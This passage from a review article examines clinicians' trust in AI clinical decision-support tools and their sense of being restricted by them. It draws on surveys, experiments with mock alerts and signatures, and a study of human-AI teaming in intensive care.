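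In a review of 131 studies, Ackerhans and colleagues found threats to clinicians' control, autonomy or role in 58 and gains in 15. The ratio partly reflects whom researchers studied, since 45 of the studies covered only physicians and ten only nurse practitioners. The review also suggests that physicians' sense of threat stays fairly constant from the first trials into long-term use, whereas nurses and pharmacists often come to see a system as supporting them. This pattern is not firmly established, because only 28 of the studies followed people over time and the comparison is mostly between different hospitals using different tools.

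The publisher Elsevier allowed a better comparison by asking both professions the same question at the same time. It surveyed 2,065 physicians and 692 nurses from 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026, according to TechTarget. Its press release, *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026), reports that 46% of the nurses and 37% of the physicians believed that AI enhances their autonomy. With samples of this size, a gap of nine percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but it could come from a different mix of countries in the two groups or from differences in what nurses and physicians do with AI.

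The question was also about whether AI enhances physicians' autonomy. Some of the 63% who did not agree may think that it makes no difference, so the result does not show that 63% of physicians feel restricted.

Nurses were more positive about AI than physicians but felt less heard. According to the press release, 41% of nurses said their views are rarely or never reflected in "AI decision-making". On Elsevier's page for the full report, *Clinician of the Future 2026*, the same figure refers to organisational decision-making in general. Only 19% of physicians thought nurses' views went unrepresented.

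### German physicians on control and dependence

German researchers have surveyed physicians about AI several times in recent years. For *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* (2026), Giebel, Raszke and colleagues contacted 7,475 physicians with intensive care experience between August and October 2024. Of these, 620 (8.3%) returned the questionnaire, and the team analysed 445 responses. The respondents were mostly men over 50, and 92% were senior or chief physicians. Many presumably have a say in what their hospital buys, so their answers fall somewhere between those of managers and ordinary ward physicians.

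None of the published items on AI in healthcare directly covers trust, control or dependence. The questionnaire had another 27 questions on decision-support systems, which the article does not analyse. The item closest to trust is about AI in medicine generally, and 81% of respondents were positive about its use. For control, the closest item is the statement that objective values are not always sufficient for medical decisions, and 87% agreed with it. This suggests that respondents want to keep room for their own judgement, but it does not suggest that they think a tool would take that room away.

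In addition, 87% agreed that the treating physician must always be able to understand the results of an AI application, and 64% agreed totally. This is consistent with the German managers' modest interest in how AI works, because physicians may want the reasons for a recommendation without wanting to study the technology, as in the earlier antibiotic interviews.

Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues (2025) asked directly about control in *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a survey of 498 German physicians conducted between February 2021 and January 2022. The physicians leaned towards disagreeing that the use of AI leads to a loss of control in one's job, with an average of 2.33 out of 5 on the original scale. The published average is 3.67 (6 − 2.33) because the team reversed the scoring of negative statements, so that a higher number means a more favourable view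 of AI.

At around the same time, most of the physicians in the antibiotic interviews named giving up authority or responsibility as a hindrance. The difference may come from the kind of tool. Heinrichs and colleagues presented AI mainly as an aid to diagnosis, and 61% of their respondents were radiologists. A program that names a drug comes closer to making the decision than one that marks a spot on an X-ray, which leaves the radiologist free to write the report she would have written anyway. The questions also differed, and a physician can name a possible hindrance without expecting it to happen to her.

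Another weakness of the control item is that answers to it correlated with answers on feeling tense or anxious about digital change. Some of the physicians who agreed may have been expressing a general unease about computers, without any particular restriction in mind.

German surgeons worried more about depending on AI than about being controlled by it. *German surgeons' perspective on the application of artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* (Henn, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2025) analysed 263 responses to an online survey of a surgical society's members in late 2023. Of these surgeons, 81% were concerned about losing decision-making skills, about half about the transparency of AI, and only a quarter about their jobs. They could only agree or disagree with a prepared list of concerns, so it is not clear how many would have brought up skill loss themselves.

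In December 2023, Heinrichs and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians, who talked about dependence on AI. One intensive care physician predicted his own overreliance: "I simply wouldn't check it anymore because I would just blindly rely on it." A radiologist expected some colleagues to err by following the AI because it is an AI, and others by contradicting it for the same reason. Several interviewees wanted an explanation mainly when the AI disagreed with them, which would not protect them when they and the AI make the same mistake.

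Henn and colleagues also suggest dropping the word "trust" for machines. They favour the view that trust belongs to relationships between people, such as a patient and her surgeon, and that "reliance" better describes a person's relationship with a tool. The distinction is sensible, but their survey did not measure reliance in the sense of acting on a tool's output. The surgeons were describing what they feared, and most were probably not using such a tool.

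### The large surveys of 2026

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional body of physicians in the US, surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026. Only about a quarter worked mainly in a hospital. The summary of the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that over 80% currently use AI professionally. That figure combines the 72% who had built at least one use of AI into their practice with the 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered. Use has grown quickly, from 38% in 2023 and 48% in 2024.

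Wolters Kluwer, which sells reference works and software to clinicians, commissioned the polling firm Ipsos to survey 203 physicians and 152 nurses in the US in March 2026. Nearly three quarters of the physicians and 70% of the nurses used AI for work at least once a week, Healthcare Dive reported, compared with 38% and 46% who reported using it the year before. In Elsevier's worldwide survey, the share of clinicians who had used AI for work rose from 26% to 48% in the previous edition, according to HLTH's *Elsevier Survey Reveals Growing Clinician AI Adoption Despite Trust and Training Gaps* (2025), but only to 49% in 2026. Growth may have continued in the US while slowing elsewhere, though differences in the questions could also explain some of the gap between the surveys.

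Elsevier's overall percentages appear to give physicians and nurses equal weight, although three times as many physicians answered. For example, 57% of physicians and 41% of nurses used AI, and the overall figure is 49%, exactly halfway between. Several other results follow the same pattern. Rai reports in *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* that 37% of all respondents considered AI tools trustworthy, and the nurses' edition of *Clinician of the Future 2026* gives 42% for nurses. If Elsevier averaged these answers in the same way, the figure for physicians was about 32%.

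Trust varied much more between countries than between professions. It was 54% in Japan and 49% in China, but 21% in the United Kingdom and 19% in the United States. The tools are probably not much worse in the United States than in Japan, so the answers must depend a good deal on something other than their quality.

Fear of skill loss is common in all the surveys that asked about it, but the share of respondents who report it depends heavily on the question.

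| Survey | What respondents were asked about | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Henn and colleagues, German surgeons | Concern about losing decision-making skills | 81% |
| Wolters Kluwer (2026), US physicians and nurses | Skill loss as one of the greatest risks of relying too much on AI | 74% |
| AMA, US physicians | Any concern about skill loss, including mild concern | 88% |
| AMA, US physicians | Marked concern about the skills of students and residents | 70% |
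| AMA, US physicians | Marked concern about colleagues' skills | 40% |
| AMA, US physicians | Marked concern about their own skills | 28% |

Clinicians' overreliance on AI is a premise of the Wolters Kluwer question, so 74% is not the share who expect to lose skills. The AMA results are the most revealing because the same physicians rated their concern for themselves, their colleagues and trainees, and it rose in that order. Worrying most about trainees is reasonable because they may never acquire skills that experienced physicians would only have to maintain. But physicians can't all be less at risk than their colleagues, so some are probably too confident about themselves. Concern about their own skills was more common among physicians in their first ten years of practice (35%) than among those with over 30 years (21%). None of these surveys tested anyone's skills.

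Only 27% of the Wolters Kluwer respondents said that their organisation had published a policy on generative AI, according to TechTarget's *Survey: GenAI governance falling behind rapid provider adoption*. Of those, 35% (about 9% of all respondents) knew of guidelines for checking the accuracy of outputs, and 22% (about 6% of all respondents) knew of a policy that set out the responsibilities of the clinician and the tool. The hospitals may have had other policies, but those are unlikely to affect physicians who don't know about them.

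More nurses than physicians were aware of a policy (36% compared with 21%). Fierce Healthcare's *Docs more burned out, skeptical of AI than nurses, survey report finds* reports that in the Elsevier survey, 51% of nurses and 27% of physicians rated their institution's governance of AI positively, while 46% of nurses and 18% of physicians rated its training positively. One possible explanation, which none of the surveys tested, is that hospitals give nurses more of their instructions as written protocols, so nurses see more of the rules and find them less of an imposition.

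Elsevier's press release seems to overstate the gaps in training and governance by counting every clinician without a positive opinion as having a negative one. It reports that 68% of clinicians said their training was insufficient and 60% lacked confidence in governance. According to Rai, 32% rated training positively and 40% rated governance positively, so each pair of figures adds up to exactly 100%.

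In the AMA survey, 85% of physicians wanted to be either consulted about adopting AI in their practice (55%) or responsible for it (30%). This is the survey's closest result on autonomy, though it concerns choosing a tool rather than working with it.

### Use without trust, and what people mean by AI

In Elsevier's survey, 49% of clinicians used AI for work and 37% considered it trustworthy, so at least 12% used AI without considering it trustworthy. The share could be much larger, because some of those who trusted AI may not have used it. The gap between use and trust is wider in the US, where the AMA found that 72% of physicians used AI and Elsevier found that 19% of clinicians trusted it. The two samples differ, but many American physicians probably use AI tools they do not consider trustworthy.

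Use of AI can rise quickly without much trust, as long as it spreads mainly through tasks where trust is hardly necessary because errors are harmless or easy to catch. A physician who asks a chatbot to summarise a paper can open the paper, and one who lets software draft a visit note can correct the draft. She saves time even if she checks every line. Trust also changes with the stakes. The Emory clinicians surveyed by Darla and colleagues trusted AI much less for critically ill patients than for stable ones.

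In the AMA survey, physicians most commonly used AI to summarise research and standards of care (39%, up from 13% in 2024), followed by writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Of the uses the AMA names, assistive diagnosis is the clearest example of decision support in the sense used here. Only 17% of physicians used AI for this, up from 12%, which is fewer than one in four of those who used AI at all.

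The other large surveys have the same problem. Wolters Kluwer's questions on use and policy were about generative AI, which physicians and nurses mainly used to summarise literature or analyse data. Among AI users in Elsevier's survey, 56% frequently or always used general tools such as ChatGPT, while 34% used tools made for clinical work that often, up from 22% a year earlier.

In intensive care, "AI" can mean automated equipment rather than decision support. *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals* describes an international survey in which 68% of respondents had encountered AI as ventilator modes that adjust themselves to the patient. These modes aren't decision support, because they act without a clinician's decision. Only 13% of respondents had encountered AI as a decision-support system, and two mentioned language models.

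It is hard to tell from surveys about AI whether clinicians feel restricted by decision-support tools, because respondents may be thinking of chatbots. A chatbot does nothing until the clinician opens it, and it cannot hold up an order. If a nurse says that AI enhances her autonomy and has a chatbot in mind, her answer is not evidence of how she would feel about a sepsis alert that she has to answer before she can continue. A physician may also be very annoyed by an alert that uses a trained model but not mention it in a survey about AI, because she doesn't know that it is AI. The 2026 surveys are good evidence that clinicians use chatbots and note-writing software a lot, but fairly weak evidence about the tools that hospitals install to influence decisions.

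### Control as a condition of trust

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, a July 2025 review by Tun, Rahman and colleagues, avoids this confusion by covering only decision support. It includes 27 studies from January 2020 to November 2024 and groups the factors that affect trust into eight themes. Most are familiar, such as transparency, training, usability and clinical reliability. Another theme, "customization and control", covers adapting a tool to clinical needs while leaving the decision to the clinician.

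This theme connects trust with the feeling of being restricted, which most surveys treat separately. Clinicians may trust a tool more if they know they can overrule it, so making a tool more compulsory could reduce their trust even if its predictions stay the same. This idea fits the TREWS interviews, in which physicians trusted a system that did not block their work. But 16 of the 27 studies were qualitative, and the designs varied too much for Tun and colleagues to estimate how much each factor matters, so control could be the most or least important of the eight. They also included studies of trust, acceptance or reliance, so the review cannot separate what makes clinicians think well of a tool from what makes them follow it. Tun and colleagues recommend more research on how trust differs between healthcare professions, which the general surveys cover only for AI as a whole.

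Most of the quantitative findings here rest on agreement scales, and the same answers can support different conclusions. Suppose 100 clinicians respond to the statement "this tool restricts me", and 40 agree, 20 are neutral and 40 disagree. Under the Swedish rule of 60%, restriction would not count as a barrier. The average would be about 3, and Sambasivan and colleagues described an average only slightly higher as some degree of threat. If a press release counted the neutral answers as negative, as Elsevier's seems to have done for training, it could report that 60% of clinicians do not feel free. Readers need the full distribution of answers to judge any of these claims.

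Agreement scales also don't require respondents to weigh one feature against another. The 87% of German intensive care physicians who said that AI results must always be comprehensible did not have to say how much accuracy they would give up for this, or how many extra minutes they would spend per patient. Some would probably accept a less comprehensible tool if it caught more cases of sepsis. In the same questionnaire, Giebel and colleagues included a discrete choice experiment, in which respondents choose between versions of a tool that are each better in some respects and worse in others. These choices show which features matter most to respondents, even those who would call every feature important on an agreement scale.

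## Studies of how clinicians react to particular designs

In these studies, clinicians react to the same concrete design, and researchers can change a feature to see whether the reaction changes. Most of the studies use written cases or mock screens. They suggest that clinicians mind being blocked, or being held responsible for what a tool recommended, much more than they mind getting advice.

### Alerts that block the work

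Van Biesen, Van Cauwenberge and colleagues (2022), in *An exploration of expectations and perceptions of practicing physicians*, interviewed 30 physicians at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium in July and August 2021. Half were senior staff, and the rest were junior staff or still in training. The hospital's electronic record had no decision support at the time, so the physicians had little experience with it.

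The team used a Q-sort, in which people rank statements against one another and so cannot rate every feature as important. The team wrote 30 statements about what a hypothetical tool might do and divided them among four cases: two about medication orders, one about a diagnosis and one about a complex clinical problem. The statements differed in how well the tool explained its advice, how it expressed its certainty, whether it interrupted the physician and what kind of task it helped with. Each physician ranked the statements for each case while thinking aloud. The team then used factor analysis to group physicians with similar rankings, and analysed the recorded comments separately.

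Van Biesen and colleagues call an interruption obstructive if it has no "ignore" button, as with a hard stop. Nearly all the physicians in their study disliked interruptions, especially obstructive ones. In the first medication case, every group gave the lowest rank to a statement in which the tool blocked the physician without explaining why.

The physicians' comments suggest several reasons. They feared a flood of messages, extra clicks and a loss of human control. Some also thought they could not simply ignore a tool's suggestion, and might order unnecessary tests to be safe. This last worry applies even to tools that do not block any actions.

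Clinicians found a block more acceptable when the tool suggested an alternative. In the first case, this consistently softened the objections of the largest group (15 members). A physician whose drug order is blocked must still treat the patient, and an alternative at least gives her a next step.

Safety also affected how some physicians viewed blocks. In the second medication case, seven physicians rated blocks very favourably when they made treatment safer, while another three disliked them regardless. The groups in this case contained only 16 of the 30 physicians, presumably because the others' rankings did not clearly fit any group. The paper concludes that physicians accept blocks that increase safety, but the rankings support this for only some of them. One physician thought blocks would be good for "cowboys" who think they know best. People may accept a restriction more easily when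 they expect it to restrain somebody else, much as physicians in the AMA survey worried more about their colleagues' skills than their own.

Some of the Ghent physicians would accept a block if they could override it by giving a reason, or if senior enough users could override it. Overrides matter most in exceptional cases, where the standard advice is wrong for the patient. But a tired resident might comply rather than give a reason, and if only senior staff could override a block, junior physicians would be as restricted as before.

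### Explanations, detailed advice and signatures

The Ghent physicians associated explanations with feeling in control. A physician who can see which factors led to a recommendation can check them against her own reasoning. Several physicians regretted that they could not question a tool as they would a colleague. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* reports a similar reaction from perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery. They preferred optional advice and liked explanations presented as a decision tree, which one perfusionist said "allows me to construct my own decision making as well".

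Van Biesen and colleagues report that most of their respondents were satisfied with any explanation, correct or not, because it gave them a means of control. A physician could feel in control without critically understanding the recommendation, for example when following a wrong one that came with a plausible explanation. The study used rankings of statements, which cannot show whether explanations improve decisions.

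Ackerhans (2025), in *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested explanations in an experiment along with two other features. Between late 2022 and summer 2023, 292 people in Germany read about an invented tool that estimated a patient's risk of developing sepsis within 48 hours. The experiment randomly assigned each person to one of eight versions, which covered every combination of three features:

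- **Explanation.** The tool either showed the patient data behind the risk score or gave only the score.
- **Detailed advice.** It either named specific measures, such as changing a catheter, and linked to the treatment guideline, or made a general call for prevention.
- **Signature.** It either required the user to sign to acknowledge the prediction and confirm the planned measures, or did not.

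The respondents then rated how much they trusted the tool and how much it threatened their professional identity. The threat measure is close to perceived restriction because one of its statements was that using the tool "reduces my control over clinical decisions". The table gives the estimated effect of adding each feature, in points on a five-point scale.

| Added feature | Trust | Threat to professional identity |
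|---|---|---|
| Explanation | +0.51 | +0.35 |
| Detailed advice | +0.26 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Signature | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.34 |

The finding most relevant to restriction is that requiring a signature raised the sense of threat but had no detectable effect on trust. Clinicians may therefore trust a tool's predictions just as much and still resent having to sign for them. Because signing meant both accepting accountability and confirming the measures, respondents may have objected to either or both.

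It is doubtful that explanations made respondents feel more threatened. The 0.35 is the effect at a given level of trust, and it probably applies only to a tool with neither of the other features, because the effect of an explanation could vary with those features in the statistical model. Explanations also raised trust, and respondents who trusted the tool more felt slightly less threatened. Ackerhans estimated the total effect of an explanation on threat at only 0.07 points, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.43).

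The effect of a signature may also be smaller than the table suggests. Across all eight versions, the reported correlation between signature and threat implies a difference of about 0.17 points, half the figure in the table. This may be because signing bothered people less when the tool explained its score.

Few respondents seem to have felt very threatened by any version. The average threat score was 1.9 out of 5, compared with 3.15 for the threat to autonomy among the physicians in Kuala Lumpur. But 278 of the 292 respondents were medical students, while eight were physicians and six were nurses. Students have little professional autonomy to lose, because someone else still makes the decisions. Ackerhans chose them as future users who are still forming a professional identity. This sample is reasonable for studying newcomers, but it provides little evidence about senior physicians who are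 used to making the final decision.

Ackerhans describes detailed advice as deep integration into the clinical workflow, although the respondents were reading a scenario and the tool did not interrupt any work. Detailed advice had no effect on how threatened they felt, but physicians might still not tolerate the same advice in a pop-up.

### Patient severity and who acts first

The Emory study, which Darla and colleagues published in October 2026, found that 75% of respondents would trust AI for a stable ward patient. The figure was 47% for a deteriorating ward patient, 44% for an emergency patient without a clear diagnosis, and 44% for a critically ill patient. These three lower figures did not differ significantly from one another, so trust seems to have dropped as soon as the patient was no longer stable, without falling further for sicker patients.

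Five of the interviewees, all physicians or advanced practice providers, also worked through a case of septic shock. They were sceptical of using AI for the initial fluids and for choosing antibiotics in an uncomplicated case, where they could follow a protocol. They were more open to it for complicated decisions, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure, but often only if they trusted the underlying data.

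These reactions can be consistent with the survey, because a sicker patient does not always mean a harder decision. A physician may want help with a hard decision and still be slow to trust it, since a mistake would be serious. Darla and colleagues suggest that hospitals introduce AI tools for lower-risk patients first, so that trust can grow, and propose testing this. The septic shock case gives some reason to doubt this approach, because if clinicians see little need for help with simple decisions, they may at first find the tool a nuisance. However, five people are too few to settle this, and 41 of the 57 survey respondents wanted AI to help choose antibiotics.

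The interviewees also compared pairs of mock alerts, including the opt-in and opt-out versions about intravenous fluids. Ten of the 11 preferred the opt-in version, which had buttons to accept or reject a switch to another fluid. In the opt-out version, the software had already ordered the other fluid, and a clinician who didn't want it had to cancel the order. The interviewees seem to have wanted the software to wait for their decision. Their preference is not evidence that they wanted a tool they could ignore, because both versions were alerts.

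Two other preferences, for transparency and for alerts that do not mention AI, are hard to reconcile. All 57 survey respondents rated transparency as important or very important, and seven of the 11 interviewees preferred an alert with a fuller rationale and a link to the research. Yet eight of the 11 preferred an alert that did not mention AI. Some were tired of the term, and one nurse thought that seeing it on everything could undermine trust. Darla and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital following this preference would be hiding something that clinicians might reasonably expect to know.

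They also warn against reading much into these choices. Each pair of alerts differed in several features, and every interviewee saw the pairs in the same order. All the alerts came from one tool, and several members of the team are running a trial of it. Six of the 11 interviewees were nurses, whom the team left out of the septic shock case because the decisions may be outside their scope of practice. The preference for opt-in therefore comes largely from people who might not place the order themselves.

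### Recommendations and the freedom to disagree

A recommendation can feel restrictive even when the clinician is free to ignore it. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, using a mock display for teams that treat severely injured children. Team leaders have very little time to decide whether a child needs a blood transfusion or neurosurgery.

The researchers began by asking physicians at a children's hospital in Washington what they wanted from the tool's display. Of 19 who answered a survey, 17 wanted it to recommend interventions. In separate interviews, one emergency physician said that a label of "medium risk" would only make him wonder whether the tool was recommending treatment. But interviewees worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation, especially if the patient's record preserved it.

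In the experiment, 35 surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers from six US health systems each judged 12 simulated cases, based on real cases that had been difficult to decide. For each one, they listened to a report of about 90 seconds and then had 30 seconds to answer. Three cases had no AI support, and three had a display that collected the findings as they arrived and highlighted abnormal ones. The other six had the same display, plus a risk prediction and a recommendation at the end. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

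The table compares the odds of a correct decision (correct decisions divided by incorrect ones). An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone, against no support | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, against no support | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
| Information and recommendation, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

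Participants did better with the full display than with no support, but the experiment does not show that adding a recommendation to the information helped. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, the participant had moved on before it appeared. Participants changed a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times after seeing a correct recommendation, and changed to a wrong answer twice after seeing a wrong recommendation.

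Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and some welcomed a reason to stop and think when the tool disagreed with them. Twelve ignored the recommendations, often because they thought the advice lacked nuance or did not know how the developers had trained the system. Several worried that going against a recommendation could lose them their team's trust or expose them to legal liability. One surgical resident said, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". The tool allowed this resident to disagree. The pressure to agree would come from colleagues, courts and a junior doctor's uncertainty, and a hospital cannot remove that pressure just by adding an override button.

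Participants had fewer concerns about the display that gave only information, which one participant called "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues caution that such a display can also mislead by emphasising the wrong finding or leaving out what nobody has measured yet. It could narrow a clinician's attention without making her feel restricted, so how restricted clinicians feel is not a reliable guide to how strongly a design steers them.

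Another way to preserve the clinician's judgement is to let her decide what the advice should aim for. Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, tested this with 13 psychiatrists and nine primary care physicians, who chose antidepressants for three invented patients. For each of five drugs, the tool showed simulated probabilities of remission and of three side effects. One version left the physician to weigh these herself. The other two combined them into a score for each drug *j*,

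S_j = Σ w_i v_ij / Σ w_i,

where v_ij is the predicted value of outcome *i* for that drug, converted to a common scale, and w_i is the weight given to the outcome. In the fixed version, three senior psychiatrists had set the weights for each patient. In the adjustable version, the physician set them with sliders and the ranking of the drugs changed as she did so. For one patient, sertraline had the best chance of remission (46%) but a 25% risk of sexual dysfunction, while bupropion had figures of 39% and 5%. This patient was very concerned about sexual side effects, so a physician could give them more weight and see how far bupropion rose.

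The physicians rated the adjustable version most useful, at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for fixed weights and 3.3 for probabilities alone. One objected that weighing outcomes is "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing". This complaint is about the tool's value judgments rather than its predictions, so it is more specific than a general loss of control. One primary care physician, however, preferred the fixed weights and saw little point in an AI that left the weighting to the user.

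Kleinerman and colleagues also found that physicians changed their initial choice of drug most often with adjustable weights, in six of 18 choices (33%) compared with three of 19 (16%) for fixed weights. The difference is only three physicians, so it is weak evidence that giving clinicians more control makes them more willing to use a tool's predictions. The invented patients also had no known best drug, so a changed choice was not necessarily a better one.

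### When a block is worth its cost

A hospital may be right to keep a block that clinicians dislike, because some orders are dangerous enough that stopping them matters more than the prescriber's convenience. Many clinicians agree. The Boston clinicians whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed wanted the degree of interruption to match the danger. For a high safety risk, one was content with an alert where "you must respond to it before you can move on". These interviews support the Ghent finding about safety with evidence from clinicians who received real pop-ups every day.

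The argument for a block depends on how often it is right and on what a gentler alert would achieve. Suppose that a share *p* of the orders it stops are truly harmful, that each harmful order does damage *H*, and that delaying a sound order costs *D*. Suppose also that a dismissible alert would already prevent a share *s* of the harmful orders, at negligible cost. If the block stops all the harmful orders and delays all the sound ones, it is better than the dismissible alert when

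p × (1 − s) × H > (1 − p) × D.

In an invented case, 5% of the stopped orders are harmful and the harm is 50 times as bad as a delay. If clinicians ignore the dismissible alert completely (s = 0), the left side is 2.5 and the right side 0.95, in units of *D*, so the block is justified. If the dismissible alert already prevents 80% of the harmful orders (s = 0.8), the left side falls to 0.5 and the block does more harm than good, even though the orders are just as dangerous.

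Penn Medicine describes a trial in which a nearly hard stop got the desired response about four times as often as usual practice. A review board ended the trial early because four patients received needed drugs late, though none were harmed. *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) found that only a hard stop on tests for a bowel infection lowered a New York hospital's reported infection rate. However, that rate counts positive tests, so it can fall simply because physicians order fewer tests.

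The features that made blocks more acceptable to the Ghent physicians can also make the blocks safer. Letting physicians override a block by giving a reason reduces *D*, because a physician with an unusual patient is delayed by a minute rather than a day. Suggesting an alternative also reduces *D*. These features are therefore worth having even if a hospital cares only about its patients.

Blocks are easier to justify for well-established dangers, such as a known interaction between two drugs, than for predictions. With TREWS, clinicians confirmed sepsis in about a third of all alerts. That rate is useful for an alert that prompts a physician to look at a patient, but a block at the same threshold would delay work for many patients in whom clinicians did not confirm sepsis. Developers could raise the threshold so that the tool blocked work only when sepsis was nearly certain, but it would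 then miss more cases.

The formula leaves out the consequences of frustration. Each block can add to alert fatigue, so one that is justified by itself can still make a system worse. The Boston hospital group had thousands of interruptive alerts but retired at most two a month, partly because the committees that had approved them were reluctant to remove them. The safety argument for an alert may no longer hold years after its approval, once practice has changed.

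### Reactions to tools that people have not used

A clinician who rates a mock alert sees it once, with time to think, and cannot know how she would feel about seeing it for the fortieth time in a night shift. The Ghent physicians mentioned alert fatigue only as a theoretical problem, which Van Biesen and colleagues attribute to the lack of decision support at the physicians' hospital. With experience, the physicians might have disliked interruptions even more, or they might have disliked them less if the alerts had proved useful.

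According to Ackerhans, laboratory studies suggest that trust in decision-support tools starts high and falls as users notice inconsistencies, while field studies suggest that it can start low and rise with use. This leaves open whether reactions to a hypothetical tool are more likely to be too favourable or too critical. The students also signed for invented patients and would never have to explain their signatures to a court, so the experiment may understate how threatening a real signature would feel.

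Clinicians' preferences are also weak evidence of which design would lead to better care. Darla and colleagues write of a "preference-effectiveness paradox", meaning that the alerts clinicians like are not necessarily the ones that work. Their study did not measure whether either version of the alert worked, so it cannot show that this happened at Emory. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, gives the idea some support, because it found evidence from randomised trials only for interruptive alerts. The review's studies of passive alerts also had positive results, but none was a randomised trial, so passive alerts may work just as well.

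Darla and colleagues suggest surveying the same clinicians again after they have used the fluid-switching tool. If the clinicians rated the mock alert and the real one on the same scale, their ratings would show how well the first reaction predicted the second. The tool's logs could show whether the clinicians who objected most to losing control also rejected its advice.

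## Research on dividing hospital work between people and AI

Clinicians may object to the job a hospital gives an AI tool as well as to the tool's design. Researchers in human-AI teaming study how to divide work between people and AI, and which should check the other.

### Four levels and six intensive care tasks

In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* (2024), Bienefeld, Keller and Grote approached these questions in three steps. Bienefeld, a work psychologist at ETH Zurich, first watched staff in six intensive care units for 30 morning shifts. The team identified six core tasks from her notes, and the heads of two units checked the analysis.

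The second step was a Delphi survey of 19 data scientists from universities and health technology companies. They read a short description of each task and chose one of four levels of teaming, considering only what the technology could do:

- Level 1: AI cannot significantly improve on what people do.
- Level 2: AI improves a person's performance, but the task always needs a person.
- Level 3: AI could do the task alone, but human input makes the result more reliable.
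- Level 4: AI does the task without human input, and people step in only when something goes wrong.

Levels 2 and 3 differ mainly in who leads. A physician who considers a suggested drug before deciding what to prescribe is working at level 2, while one who corrects a report that software drafted is working at level 3.

The survey ended after the third round, when more than 70% of the data scientists agreed on every task. They also said whether hospitals should use AI for each task at all, taking social and ethical concerns into account.

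| Task | Level chosen | Agreement, first round | Agreement, third round | Hospitals should use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 64% | 73% | 92% |
| Documenting clinical information | 3 | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 82% | 100% | 92% |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | 2 | 82% | 90% | 92% |
| Diagnosing | 2 | 82% | 90% | 53% |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90% | 90% | 0% |

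The paper equates one expert with 9.1%, so the agreement figures seem to come from 11 people rather than 19. It reports no dropouts and does not explain the difference. If 11 people answered, eight of them agreed on monitoring, and agreement passed the 70% threshold because one person changed their mind. Bienefeld and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the group's answers between rounds also puts some pressure on outliers to conform.

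In the third step, the team interviewed 61 intensive care clinicians (25 physicians and 36 nurses) for at least an hour each. The clinicians discussed the tasks instead of voting on levels, so the claim that they chose the same levels rests on the researchers' reading of the interviews. The clinicians welcomed automatic monitoring, but only if it was reliable enough that they did not have to watch it. One nurse said that with existing systems she still did the monitoring herself, which made it "more like a double effort". A resident wanted warnings about drug interactions when prescribing but thought letting a system start a treatment by itself would be too dangerous.

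A tool can work at different Zurich levels for different tasks, which a single overall level can hide. TREWS monitors patients without human input (level 4) but leaves the diagnosis and treatment of sepsis to clinicians (level 2). *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots in clinical care, recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who sets goals, overrides the system and remains accountable. The fourth is the most relevant to whether clinicians feel restricted, and it could differ completely between two tools at the same Zurich level.

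### The disagreement about diagnosis

Almost all of the data scientists thought AI could help a physician diagnose, but they split 53% to 47% (ten to nine, if all 19 answered) on whether hospitals should use it for diagnosis. Some opponents cited bias and a lack of transparency. Others thought using AI would undermine physicians' sense of who they are, and one compared it to "messing with the Hippocratic oath".

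All the clinicians accepted AI in diagnosis as long as they kept the final decision. None expressed concern about their own status, but they worried that a tool would standardise care and miss what was unusual about a patient.

The data scientists predicted that clinicians would feel threatened, but the clinicians did not report this. That is a reason to be careful with second-hand accounts of what clinicians feel, including a manager's. However, some clinicians may have felt threatened without saying so, since it is easier to tell an interviewer that you are worried about patients than about your own standing. The review by Ackerhans and colleagues showed that the feeling is not rare. Keeping the final decision protects both the patient and the physician's authority, and the interviews cannot separate the two motives.

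### Control as a condition of accountability

Bienefeld and colleagues argue that a hospital should hold clinicians accountable for the results of working with a tool only if they can interpret its outputs, predict its behaviour and influence what it does. Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026), in *Taming artificial intelligence*, provide the theory behind this argument. They define control as a combination of influence, transparency and predictability. A person is accountable if she must explain and justify her conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, such as an employer or a court.

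Problems arise when one person is accountable for an outcome and another controls it. A physician who must answer for an opaque tool's mistakes wants to prevent them but may be unable to, while a developer who could correct them may have little incentive to do so without being accountable for the results.

Under this definition, an override button gives a physician influence but not the other two parts of control. She can reject any output, but the button does not help her tell which ones to reject. The clinicians in the Zurich study did not think they needed to understand the algorithm to make that judgment, and the paper compares their view to driving a car without knowing how the engine works. Bienefeld and colleagues say clinicians should know which data a prediction uses and be able to interpret the prediction for the patient in front of them, which is close to critical understanding.

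The team turned the argument into a flowchart for hospital managers and policymakers. It recommends level 4 if a tool is almost perfectly reliable and raises no ethical or social concerns. For a less reliable tool, it recommends level 2 or 3 if clinicians can interpret the tool or somebody else is accountable. If neither condition holds, it recommends staying at level 1 or not using the tool.

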